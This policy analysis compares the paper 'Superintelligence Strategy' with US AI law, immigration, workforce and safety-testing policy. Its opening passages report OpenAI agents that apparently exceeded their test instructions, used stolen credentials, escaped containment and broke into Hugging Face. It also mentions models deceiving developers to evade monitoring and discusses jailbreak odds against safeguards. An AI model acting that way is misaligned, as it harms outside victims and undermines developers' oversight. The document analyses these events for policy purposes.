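*Superintelligence Strategy* does not specify that last step, and without it the duty would add little. Even an employer can often avoid liability when an employee does something far outside the job. OpenAI could say that it had assigned its agents a test and never asked them to attack a real company. A useful statute would therefore have to make companies responsible for agents that exceed their instructions, since those agents cause the most concern.

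The duty would not remove every obstacle to a lawsuit. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not sue for negligence to recover purely financial losses. Much of Hugging Face's loss may have been the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, so OpenAI could argue that the same rule applies. Lawmakers would have to specify which losses a victim can recover.

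The paper's other measures would have helped less. An identifier shows who is behind an agent that follows the rules, but these agents were using stolen credentials. They may also have been disloyal to OpenAI, which wanted to measure their abilities, not their skill at finding the answers. But OpenAI was both their developer and their principal, so a duty of loyalty would have given no one else a claim. The duty would have been more useful as a standard for developers to use when training and testing agents.

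### What preemption would remove

The California suit relies on general laws that apply to every business. The 2025 moratorium exempted general laws that states applied to AI in the same way as to comparable systems. Bonta could therefore probably have sued under it, though OpenAI might have argued that a court order on how it tests models amounted to AI regulation.

Florida and other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces Florida's suit, which accuses the company of deceptive practices and of hiding ChatGPT's risks. By Boone's count, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot before California filed its case. Broad preemption could weaken these suits if courts treated them as attempts to regulate AI.

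Laws written specifically for AI would be more likely to be blocked. The moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53, and perhaps AB 316. Without AB 316, OpenAI could try to argue in a California court that its agents had acted on their own. Losing SB 53 would have mattered less in this case, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but many of the 80 incidents may have fallen outside it.

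The June 2026 House draft would let states regulate many uses of AI but not the development of models. The Hugging Face agents escaped during development, before OpenAI had released the models behind them. Had the draft been law, California could still have sued under its general laws, but it could not have passed a new law in response on how developers contain models during tests.

The Senate proposal would replace state AI laws with a federal duty of care, but only for catastrophic risks. A break-in that exposed five datasets probably would not count as catastrophic. If the bill also overrode state AI laws on smaller harms, victims of such a break-in could rely only on general law.

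### One national rule or fifty

The December order argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. If studying and complying with one state's AI law cost a company $20,000, fifty such laws would cost $1 million. That would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but it could pay several employees at a small firm. Agents make the problem worse because they work across state lines. An agent running on a server in Virginia might buy goods in Ohio for a customer in Texas, and all three states could claim the right to regulate the sale.

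The argument is weaker against state laws on the most advanced models. SB 53's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover few start-ups. Colorado's law was a better example of the problem, because it also covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing.

A single national rule would suit the paper's proposal in some ways. An identifier is more useful if every state recognizes it, and insurers can price policies more easily if liability is the same everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether Congress or the states should write the duties, but they recommend "light-touch legislation", such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, over no government involvement in domestic AI. They also want agents to follow the spirit of the law, and they describe relying only on existing law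 to govern AI as a low-control approach.

Preemption without federal duties would produce that low-control approach. States could not add rules as agents became more capable, and Congress would face less pressure to write its own because companies would already have the relief they wanted. The Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that members of both parties were unwilling to give up state laws without a federal law to replace them.

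States could also make their laws more uniform by adopting the same text, as they did for electronic contracts. But that took more than twenty years, which is too slow for AI agents. Congress could act sooner by setting a minimum duty of care and letting states add to it, as it did with the privacy of medical records. Companies would still face some differences between states, but people harmed by an agent could rely on at least the federal duty in every state.

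## Skilled immigration and the $100,000 H-1B fee

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making it easier for foreign AI scientists to work and settle in the United States. The Action Plan contains no immigration measure. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main American work visas for skilled foreigners. Courts have stopped the government from collecting the fee, but Trump has renewed it for a second year. His administration has also proposed a permanent fee that would affect more AI researchers.

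### Visas for AI scientists

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the immigrant scientists of the Manhattan Project and argue that American leadership in AI also depends partly on people from abroad. They cite a 2020 survey, which predates the fee, in which six in ten noncitizen AI PhDs working in the United States reported serious problems with the immigration system. Many said these problems made them more likely to leave.

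Superintelligence Strategy proposes reliable visas and residency for AI scientists and treats this as separate from wider immigration and border policy, so a government could adopt the proposal while reducing immigration overall. The paper does not define "AI scientist" or specify how many visas to offer.

Superintelligence Strategy makes a related argument in its chapter on nonproliferation. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that removing them to prevent espionage would drive talent abroad and weaken the United States. They accept that Chinese officials could press a researcher for secrets during a visit home. They propose checking people individually, partly by changing laws that discourage companies from doing thorough background checks.

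### Why the Action Plan left immigration out

Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* calls the plan's silence on immigration "a critical omission." According to the article, around half of PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and immigrants founded almost two-thirds of the top AI startups. First-generation immigrants made up three-quarters of Meta's new superintelligence team.

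The article's explanation is that skilled immigration divides the technology executives who support Trump from much of the rest of his coalition. The division became public in December 2024, when Elon Musk defended H-1B visas against Trump supporters who wanted to restrict them. Trump has taken both sides. In June 2024 he said that foreign graduates of American colleges should automatically receive green cards, which grant permanent residence. In November 2025, two months after imposing the fee, he told Fox News that the country lacked people with "certain talents".

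The explanation is plausible, since the plan's drafters had little to gain from a recommendation that would split the president's supporters. The plan's workforce measures are instead about training Americans.

### Who had to pay

Congress created the H-1B visa in 1990 for jobs that require specialized knowledge and a college degree. An employer petitions for a particular worker, who can usually stay for three years and renew for another three. Companies compete for 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, as PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) notes. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from these caps. Before the proclamation, employers paid $960 to $7,380 in fees for a first petition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* (2025).

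Trump announced the new fee on September 19, 2025, in a proclamation that took effect two days later and was to last twelve months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at first described the fee as annual, and some companies told employees abroad to return at once. Officials later explained that the fee was a single payment and did not affect existing visas.

Employers owed the fee mainly for new workers who were outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa. Renewals were exempt. Foreigners already in the country who switched to an H-1B from a student or exchange visa were also exempt if the government approved the change (Harvard International Office's *Additional updates on the presidential proclamation affecting H-1B visas* (2025)). These changes of status account for about half of new H-1B approvals. A worker who left the country while the application was pending lost the exemption.

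An AI company could therefore hire a Chinese student finishing a PhD at Stanford without paying the fee, but it owed $100,000 if it hired someone with the same skills from a university in Zurich. The fee discouraged employers from recruiting AI researchers abroad but did little to stop those trained in the United States from staying.

The proclamation also offered a way to do much of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025) lets the homeland security secretary exempt an individual, a company or a whole industry if hiring the workers is in the national interest and poses no threat to security. The secretary could have used this power to exempt AI research. Instead, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles the petitions, announced in October 2025 that exceptions would be "extraordinarily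 rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An employer had to show that no American was available for the job and that paying the fee would significantly undermine the country's interests. A well-funded AI company would have found the second condition especially hard to meet.

### The lawsuits

Immigration law allows the president to suspend or restrict the entry of a group of foreigners. The main legal question is whether that power also covers charging a fee for entry. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that it covered the H-1B fee and rejected a challenge from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

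Twenty states, all with Democratic attorneys general, had more success in Massachusetts, where Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them on June 8, 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can authorize, and that the agencies had broken the law on rulemaking. Four days later the court paused the ruling, which let USCIS collect the fee again, according to the University of Michigan International Center (2026). On July 24 a federal appeals court in Boston refused to keep the fee in force during the government's appeal. The three judges, all appointed by Democratic presidents, found that the administration had not shown it was likely to win (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

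A federal judge in California also ruled against the fee, around the start of October 2026. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that the judge found the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedures. The administration could fix that problem by inviting public comment and reissuing the policy, but fixing the problem Sorokin identified would require an act of Congress.

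Trump nevertheless extended the fee on September 18, 2026, for another year. Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025), a law firm's regularly updated guide, says USCIS still cannot collect the fee and expects the Massachusetts appeal to continue into 2027. The Chamber of Commerce is appealing its loss in Washington. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take the case.

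The repeated changes themselves burden employers. A company that petitioned for a researcher in Zurich on June 10, 2026, owed no fee, but one that petitioned on June 15 owed $100,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for "reliable" immigration pathways because a scientist choosing between countries needs to know whether an employer can bring them in.

### The proposal for a permanent fee

In August 2026, two months after Sorokin's ruling, the administration proposed a second fee on a different legal basis (Stan, 2026, *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*). The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the annual caps. The department relies on a law that lets it recover the costs of immigration services, and says the money would help pay for work done by four departments. If employers filled all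 85,000 capped places, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year.

This fee would affect AI researchers in almost the opposite way from the first one. The Stanford graduate who stays to join an AI company would no longer be exempt. Mullick (2026), in *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions*, notes that the fee could raise costs for graduates on F-1 student visas. A university recruiting from Zurich would not owe the new fee because universities are outside the caps. If a court also restored the first fee, a company hiring the Zurich researcher could owe both, a total of $203,265.

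The new fee would hurt the supply of AI scientists more, because many foreign AI researchers enter the American workforce through American graduate schools. But the fee was still a proposal when the public comment period ended in September 2026.

### The weighted lottery

When companies register more workers than the caps allow, USCIS holds a lottery. Until 2026, every worker had the same chance. Trump's proclamation directed the Department of Homeland Security to favor skilled and highly paid applicants, and a rule to do so took effect in February 2026, shortly before that year's lottery.

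The Labor Department defines four wage levels for each occupation in each area. Level I starts at about the 17th percentile of local wages and level IV at about the 67th. A worker whose salary reaches level IV gets four entries in the lottery, level III gets three, level II gets two and level I gets one. The Department of Homeland Security estimated the effect on each worker's chance of selection:

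| Wage level | Entries | Chance under the old lottery | Chance under the new lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 30% | 15% |
| II | 2 | 30% | 31% |
| III | 3 | 30% | 46% |
| IV | 4 | 30% | 61% |

Foreign graduates in science and engineering can usually work for up to three years on their student visas, so they may be able to enter the H-1B lottery three times. For those at wage level I, the chance of winning at least once in three tries falls from about 65% to 39%.

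The new lottery's effect on AI researchers depends on who hires them. The leading laboratories pay enough to place even a new PhD at wage level IV. A startup that offers a modest salary and a lot of equity may only reach level I or II, because stock does not count toward the wage level. The lottery therefore makes it easier for the largest companies to recruit graduates and harder for startups.

The rule is also an imperfect way to select the best-paid workers. It compares a salary with others in the same occupation and area, so a senior worker in a poorly paid occupation gets more entries than a junior engineer who earns more. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis that projected the proposed version would raise the median H-1B salary by only 3%. The department estimated $502 million in additional pay in the first year, or about $5,900 for each capped place.

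### What $100,000 means to different employers

The same fee is a very different burden for a startup, a university and a leading AI laboratory. The following table uses assumed costs for a worker recruited from abroad and shows the fee as a percentage of the employer's total first-year cost, including the fee.

| Hire | Assumed pay and benefits | First-year cost with the fee | Fee as a share of the total |
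|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a startup | $200,000 | $300,000 | 33% |
| Postdoctoral researcher at a university | $90,000 | $190,000 | 53% |
| Researcher at a leading AI laboratory | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | 9% |

Even spread over a three-year visa, the fee would raise the university's annual cost for its researcher by 37%, compared with 17% for the startup and 3% for the laboratory. The employer also bears the risk that the researcher will leave after a few months.

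Leading laboratories can also use the O-1 visa, for people with extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap and is not subject to the H-1B fee. A researcher with well-known papers and awards may qualify, but a promising student with one good paper probably would not. Universities can bring in some researchers on exchange visas, although certain exchange visitors must later return home for two years.

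### The administration's case

Trump argues in his Federal Register proclamation that employers use the H-1B program to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers, and that a higher fee would stop this while still letting companies hire "the best of the best". His strongest evidence is about IT outsourcing. The share of H-1B workers in IT rose from 32% in fiscal 2003 to an average of over 65% in the most recent five years. One study found that employers paid 36% less for entry-level H-1B positions than for regular workers. Trump also cites a software company that won approval for over 5,000 H-1B workers in fiscal 2025 while announcing more than 15,000 layoffs.

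Other figures in the proclamation are weaker evidence. Trump says the number of foreign workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, to almost 2.5 million, while total employment in those fields grew by only 44.5%. These figures match counts of everyone born abroad, including naturalized citizens and permanent residents. The growth in total employment, from about 7.5 million to 10.8 million, included about 2 million more US-born workers. Some US-born workers may have lost jobs or wages to H-1B workers, but immigrants did not replace US-born workers overall.

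The unemployment figures have a similar problem. The proclamation cites a rate of 3% in computer occupations in 2025, up from 2% in 2019, but the national rate was above 4%. Unemployment was higher among recent computer science graduates, at 6.1%, but higher interest rates and the end of the 2021 hiring boom could also explain much of that.

The proclamation's best economic evidence comes from a 2017 study by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales. They estimated that without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and that 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. Trump cites both results but omits the study's findings that immigration also increased the output of IT goods, lowered their prices and benefited Americans whose work complemented that of computer scientists. The study therefore supports his claim that some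 American workers lost out, but it does not show that the country as a whole did.

There is some evidence that the fee and the new lottery deterred the employers Trump criticizes. PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a reported 92% fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. These firms recruit heavily from India, so the fee would have affected them strongly. However, before the fee existed, total registrations had fallen from about 781,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2025, after an earlier USCIS change to the lottery meant that several registrations for one worker no longer improved the odds. Some of the decline among outsourcing firms may be part of that earlier trend.

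None of this evidence concerns AI research. Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025, so it is hard to believe that companies were hiring foreigners in this field mainly to save money. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a separate immigration route for AI scientists, which would still have let the administration act against outsourcing firms. The fee applied to both groups unless the secretary granted an exception.

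### Where employers and researchers went

Large companies can respond to visa limits by moving work abroad, but startups rarely have a foreign office where they can do the same. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was among the major H-1B employers expanding in India as visa procedures changed. Alphabet still benefits from the engineers it hires there, but American startups and universities lose the chance to recruit them later.

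In January 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott barred state universities and agencies from sponsoring new H-1B workers without written permission from the Texas Workforce Commission, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The federal court rulings against the fee did not lift this restriction. Abbott also asked universities to document their efforts to find qualified Texans, which is a slow process for a laboratory that needs a specialist in a small field.

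Federal H-1B statistics group AI researchers with other computer workers, so they cannot show how many AI researchers the fee kept out. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. The fee cannot explain a decline that began eight years before it, but the decline gave the United States more reason to be careful about making AI researchers more expensive to recruit.

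Researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. This supports the paper's view of Chinese nationals as a lasting source of American strength. It is weaker evidence about younger researchers, who have fewer ties to the country and more opportunities in China than the previous generation.

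China has also been trying to attract foreign talent. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, warned the administration that China was courting foreign talent just as the United States was discouraging applicants. The K visa does not solve the problems of language and permanent residence that have kept many foreign scientists away from China, so American policy probably matters more than the K visa does to Chinese and Indian researchers deciding whether to leave home.

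### The gold card and Chinese students

On the day he announced the H-1B fee, Trump created the "gold card", which offers permanent residence for a $1 million gift to the government, or $2 million if a company pays. A leading laboratory could afford this for a few valued researchers. But the card uses existing visa categories for people with exceptional records, for which a leading AI scientist can often qualify without the gift. Indian and Chinese applicants may still have to wait because of per-country limits on green cards. For most of the scientists Hendrycks and colleagues want to attract, the card is either unnecessary or far too expensive.

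Policy on Chinese students has been less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. In August Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A 2020 order still excludes many graduate students with links to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology.

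The 2020 order could keep out some people who would otherwise pass secrets to Beijing, but it judges applicants largely by where they have studied or worked. The individual checks that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends would require more staff, but could admit applicants who have ties to a suspect university and show no sign of disloyalty. Mistakes at this stage also affect future companies. Just Security reports that 72% of immigrant founders of top AI startups first came to the United States on student visas.

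## Jobs, information and political stability

Superintelligence Strategy treats political stability as part of competitiveness. It warns that AI could automate jobs faster than workers can adapt, and that misinformation and censorship could distort public decisions. The Trump administration has offered workers AI training and promised better data on the job market, but the Action Plan has no measure for sharing the gains from automation. On information, the administration has mainly tried to keep what it considers ideological bias out of the AI systems that federal agencies buy.

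### Why retraining may not be enough

The Industrial Revolution changed work over decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues think even that pace probably caused a good deal of disruption and temporary unemployment. AI could change work much faster. Retraining helps only if the new job still exists when the worker is ready. A bookkeeper who spends two years training as a paralegal gains little if AI can do most of a paralegal's work by then.

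Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that existing safety nets would be adequate. Unemployment insurance works best in a recession or when a single industry declines, because people can eventually find similar work or move to another field. Most states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, which is too short if many industries are cutting jobs at once.

Who would gain from automation depends on what AI still cannot do. If AI could design a factory in a day but the law required a licensed engineer to approve it, engineers could charge a great deal for their approval. If AI could do nearly everything, most of the gains would go to data center owners.

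### A tax on AI services and a share of compute

"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, and leaves the details for later. If Americans spent $300 billion a year on these services, a 10% tax would raise $30 billion, or about $110 for each adult. That would not replace anyone's salary, but the revenue would grow as AI took over more work. However, a company running an open-weight model on its own chips would not be buying a service, so it might owe nothing, while a competitor that replaced as many workers with a paid subscription would owe the full tax.

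*Superintelligence Strategy* also treats payments as fragile, because a later government could stop them. Workers today have leverage that does not depend on the government's generosity, because they can refuse to work. To preserve similar leverage, the paper proposes giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power that only they could activate or lease out.

Suppose the United States had 10 million AI chips and the scheme covered all of them. Each of about 340 million Americans would control one thirty-fourth of a chip. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, leasing it out all year would bring in:

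$2 × 8,760 hours ÷ 34 ≈ $515.

No company would notice if one person withheld a thirty-fourth of a chip, so the keys would give people leverage only if many acted together, as in a strike. Most people would probably lease their share through a broker, and a few large brokers could gain much of the bargaining power. The keys would also have to be very hard to bypass, because if the government or a data center's owner could run the chips without them, the scheme would be as easy to cancel as a rebate. The paper does not discuss these problems or who would pay for the chips.

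No federal law creates an AI services tax or compute keys. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a fund that, like the paper's tax, would draw revenue from the AI industry. His office says the fund would pay for worker training and for energy and water infrastructure. Unlike the paper's tax, it would not send rebates to citizens.

Eric Schmidt has since been involved in a similar proposal through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he chairs. SCSP and Nvidia set up a task force on AI and work, which Schmidt and Jensen Huang co-direct, according to the trade publication HRTech Edge. In December 2026 the task force proposed an "AI Prosperity Fund" for training, job transitions and programs that help employers keep their staff. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) notes that the proposal gives no amount and leaves open whether the money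 would come from the AI sector or from existing programs.

The federal measure most like the keys to computing power is in the budget law of July 2025 and is unrelated to AI policy. Under that law, the government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The accounts hold funds that track American stocks, so these children will own a small part of the companies that profit from AI, but they will not control any computing power.

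### What the plan offers workers

The Action Plan promises a "worker-first AI agenda". In the AGORA copy, its main recommendations are:

- to make AI skills a priority in federal funding for education and job training;
- to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training without their workers owing tax on it;
- to study AI's effects on jobs and wages with data that agencies already collect;
- to establish an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department;
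- to pay for the rapid retraining of displaced workers out of existing discretionary funds;
- to help states use their Rapid Response money, which normally helps people caught in mass layoffs, to train workers before they lose their jobs.

The last recommendation partly answers the paper's objection to retraining, because it gives workers a head start. The rest of the plan still depends on people learning new skills quickly enough. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*, Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary, argued that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change, not job loss, and concluded that the training system must adapt faster. Hendrycks and colleagues share his concern about speed but doubt that the system can adapt fast enough.

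The Labor Department's programs in 2026 were mostly about basic AI skills. In March it launched an introductory course that workers take by text message, according to HR Works' *The DOL's "Make America AI-Ready" Initiative* (2026). In April it opened a website for employers who want to add AI to their apprenticeships, the department announced.

The National Science Foundation offered the largest sum connected with these efforts, up to $224 million to spread AI knowledge, tools and training. ExecutiveGov's *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative* (2026) describes a plan for up to 56 coordination hubs in the states and territories. That is about $4 million per hub, or $1.30 per person in the American workforce, and the money is not specifically for people who have lost their jobs.

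Washington's spending on retraining people displaced by AI is hard to determine because the AI Action Plan did not create a separate budget for it. If retraining cost $10,000 per person, the entire $224 million offered by the National Science Foundation would cover only 22,400 people. In May 2025, before that offer, the White House had also proposed merging federal job training programs and cutting their funding by about $1.6 billion, more than seven times the amount the foundation offered.

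Others have tried to raise more money. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that a new nonprofit, RAISE US, is starting with more than $500 million for education and training. It plans to work mainly with states and large employers rather than the federal government. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), a July bill, would add a section on AI and job transitions to the main federal training law.

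### The Workforce Research Hub

The hub is supposed to publish regular analyses of AI's effect on work and plan for scenarios from mild to severe. It would combine government statistics with data from companies. Payroll firms and job sites can often see a change in hiring before it appears in official surveys. Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, said many of these companies had never shared such data with the government.

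Sonderling wrote that the Department of Labor planned to open the hub in January. But at the end of April 2026 Stockton still could not give a date and expected it to open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). On its *AI workforce hub* page in July, the department listed 41 founding partners but no findings, and wrote that the hub "will be" a research laboratory. It is unclear whether the hub opened later in the year.

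The hub's partners include OpenAI, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Walmart. No labor union is a partner, although Stockton called unions an important stakeholder. Companies that sell AI or use it to cut costs have an interest in which data they share, so the hub's findings will be more credible if outside researchers can check them.

Congress could make the hub permanent through the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that aims to improve forecasts of AI's effect on jobs. The bill would require the Labor Department to set up the hub and would require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Its sponsors were still seeking support at a Senate hearing in July 2026.

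Official statistics have improved in some ways and worsened in others. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which could help researchers use the same definitions. But the bureau is moving its state figures on job openings and turnover from monthly to annual releases, according to Newsroom America, so a slowdown in one state's hiring could go unnoticed for many months. Trump had already damaged confidence in the bureau in August 2025, nine days after the White House published the plan, when he fired its commissioner over weak job figures that he called rigged without giving evidence.

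### What the employment data show

AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026. The task force's final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, finds that unemployment remains relatively low and that companies adopting AI are also creating jobs. Entry-level hiring has stalled in some fields, but researchers disagree about the cause.

The best-known evidence that AI is responsible comes from an August 2025 study by three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They analyzed payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. The comparison accounted for problems that affected a whole company, such as falling sales.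 Older workers in the same occupations had no similar drop.

Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was more cautious at the July hearing. She testified that the data on young workers suggested slower hiring more than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, which would point to other causes. Both accounts may be partly right, since companies that were already hiring less could have used AI to avoid increasing hiring again.

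A hiring slowdown can do lasting damage without raising unemployment much. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring based on skills, told senators that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs might lose the work experience that prepares its future managers.

AI still assists with a fairly small share of work. According to EconoTimes, a May 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about 45% of workers used generative AI and that it assisted with 6.3% of all working hours. An August update from a related tracker put the figures at 40.5% and 5.3%. In a 40-hour week, 5.3% is about two hours, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI.

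These figures do not suggest that mass displacement has begun, but they are weak evidence about what will happen if AI can do whole jobs. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* reports that some economists expect modest near-term effects, while others, along with several leading AI developers, warn of large ones within one to five years.

Policy experts also disagree about how much to do before the effects are clear. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted measures that can change with the evidence. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty does not justify failing to help workers now. As a compromise, the SCSP task force suggests that Congress set thresholds in advance, with aid beginning once the labor market crosses them. For example, unemployment benefits could last longer if joblessness among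 recent graduates rose by two percentage points. This would avoid a slow debate during a crisis, but it requires the kind of timely data the hub was meant to provide.

### Forecasts for leaders and the public

The paper's main proposal on information is to use AI to predict events. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI systems to give accurate probabilities even when the answer is unpopular, a challenge they call the "Galileo problem". Leaders could ask such a system whether China will invade Taiwan this decade, or how much a policy would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The paper also lists forecasts as a response to the gradual erosion of human control.

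Anyone could check a forecasting system's record. If it gave an 80% chance to each of 100 events, about 80 of them should happen. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI already matched the best humans at forecasting in some areas, including geopolitics. That was somewhat optimistic, since the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly compares the two, found in October 2025 that the best human forecasters were still ahead. It projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026.

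A good forecasting record on short-term questions may not carry over to the most important ones. Nobody can score a forecast about Taiwan until the decade ends, and a single outcome would not show whether 15% had been a better estimate than 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to trust forecasts more if systems from different organizations agree. But many AI systems learn from similar data, so they could agree because they make the same mistake.

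The Action Plan does not recommend this use of AI. The hub's scenario planning is the closest federal counterpart, but it covers only the labor market.

### "Misinformation" and "woke AI"

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI can produce misinformation in huge quantities and help governments monitor people and suppress speech. They warn that heavy-handed censorship can erode trust in institutions and provoke a backlash.

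The Action Plan gives much more attention to censorship and political bias. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still test whether their systems spread false claims, but they would have one less reason to do so. The plan does address one kind of falsehood by recommending standards for detecting deepfakes offered as evidence in court.

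The plan also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 the center found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. The administration was therefore still willing to measure misinformation when it came from a foreign government.

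The order on "woke AI" requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be politically neutral, and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, a vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results. If a vendor violates the conditions and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The guidance relies on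 disclosure and sets no minimum score for models.

The truthfulness condition is the part of this policy closest to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for accurate AI and proposes a duty for AI agents not to lie, though the condition applies only to AI the government buys. The neutrality condition is riskier. The order calls DEI a destructive ideology and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which was an error by any standard. But officials would also have to decide whether less clear-cut answers, such as one about why some groups earn less than others, were factual or partisan. A company that feared losing federal contracts might then change its model for all its customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes judging AI systems partly by whether their predictions come true, which depends less on the opinions of whoever is in office.

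## Safety testing and the 2026 voluntary accord

*Superintelligence Strategy* would require AI developers to let the government test their models and to pay for part of the damage if someone used those models to do grave harm. The Trump administration also tests advanced models, and in September 2026 six companies promised the administration that they would hire outside auditors. But no federal law requires developers to accept the tests or the audits.

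### What the paper asks of developers

Hendrycks and colleagues want the government to test whether a model's safeguards hold when someone seeks help with a weapon. Officials would check whether the model could enable a non-expert to build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or make the work much easier for an expert. The government has to take part because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and a company's own testers may not recognize a dangerous answer.

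Developers train models to refuse such requests, and use filters to scan what users ask and what the model answers. According to the paper, some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around these safeguards before one succeeded. That may still not be enough. If testers make 10,000 attempts and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 would work. At that upper limit, a person who tried 5,000 times would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

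1 − (1 − 0.0003)^5,000 ≈ 78%.

Customer checks would reduce the risk. Companies would verify virologists and others who need dangerous information for their work, and cut off users who try to break the safeguards. If a company closed an account after 20 attempts, an attacker would have about a 0.6% chance of success per account and would need a new identity for each one. The real chance could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

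None of these checks would apply to a stolen model, which is one reason the paper recommends security against terrorists and insiders. Its suggestions include limiting access to staff who need it and closing the blinds during internal presentations. Companies could also claim, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, to deter thieves from using them. The government would require penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in.

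Hendrycks and colleagues would presume that a developer is partly responsible when someone misuses its AI to cause significant harm. Victims normally have to prove that a company was careless, but under this presumption the company would have to show why it should not pay. If an attack did $10 billion of damage and a court assigned the developer 10% of the blame, it would owe $1 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this approach to licensing, which nuclear plants need before they can operate, arguing that the best safeguards for AI can change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

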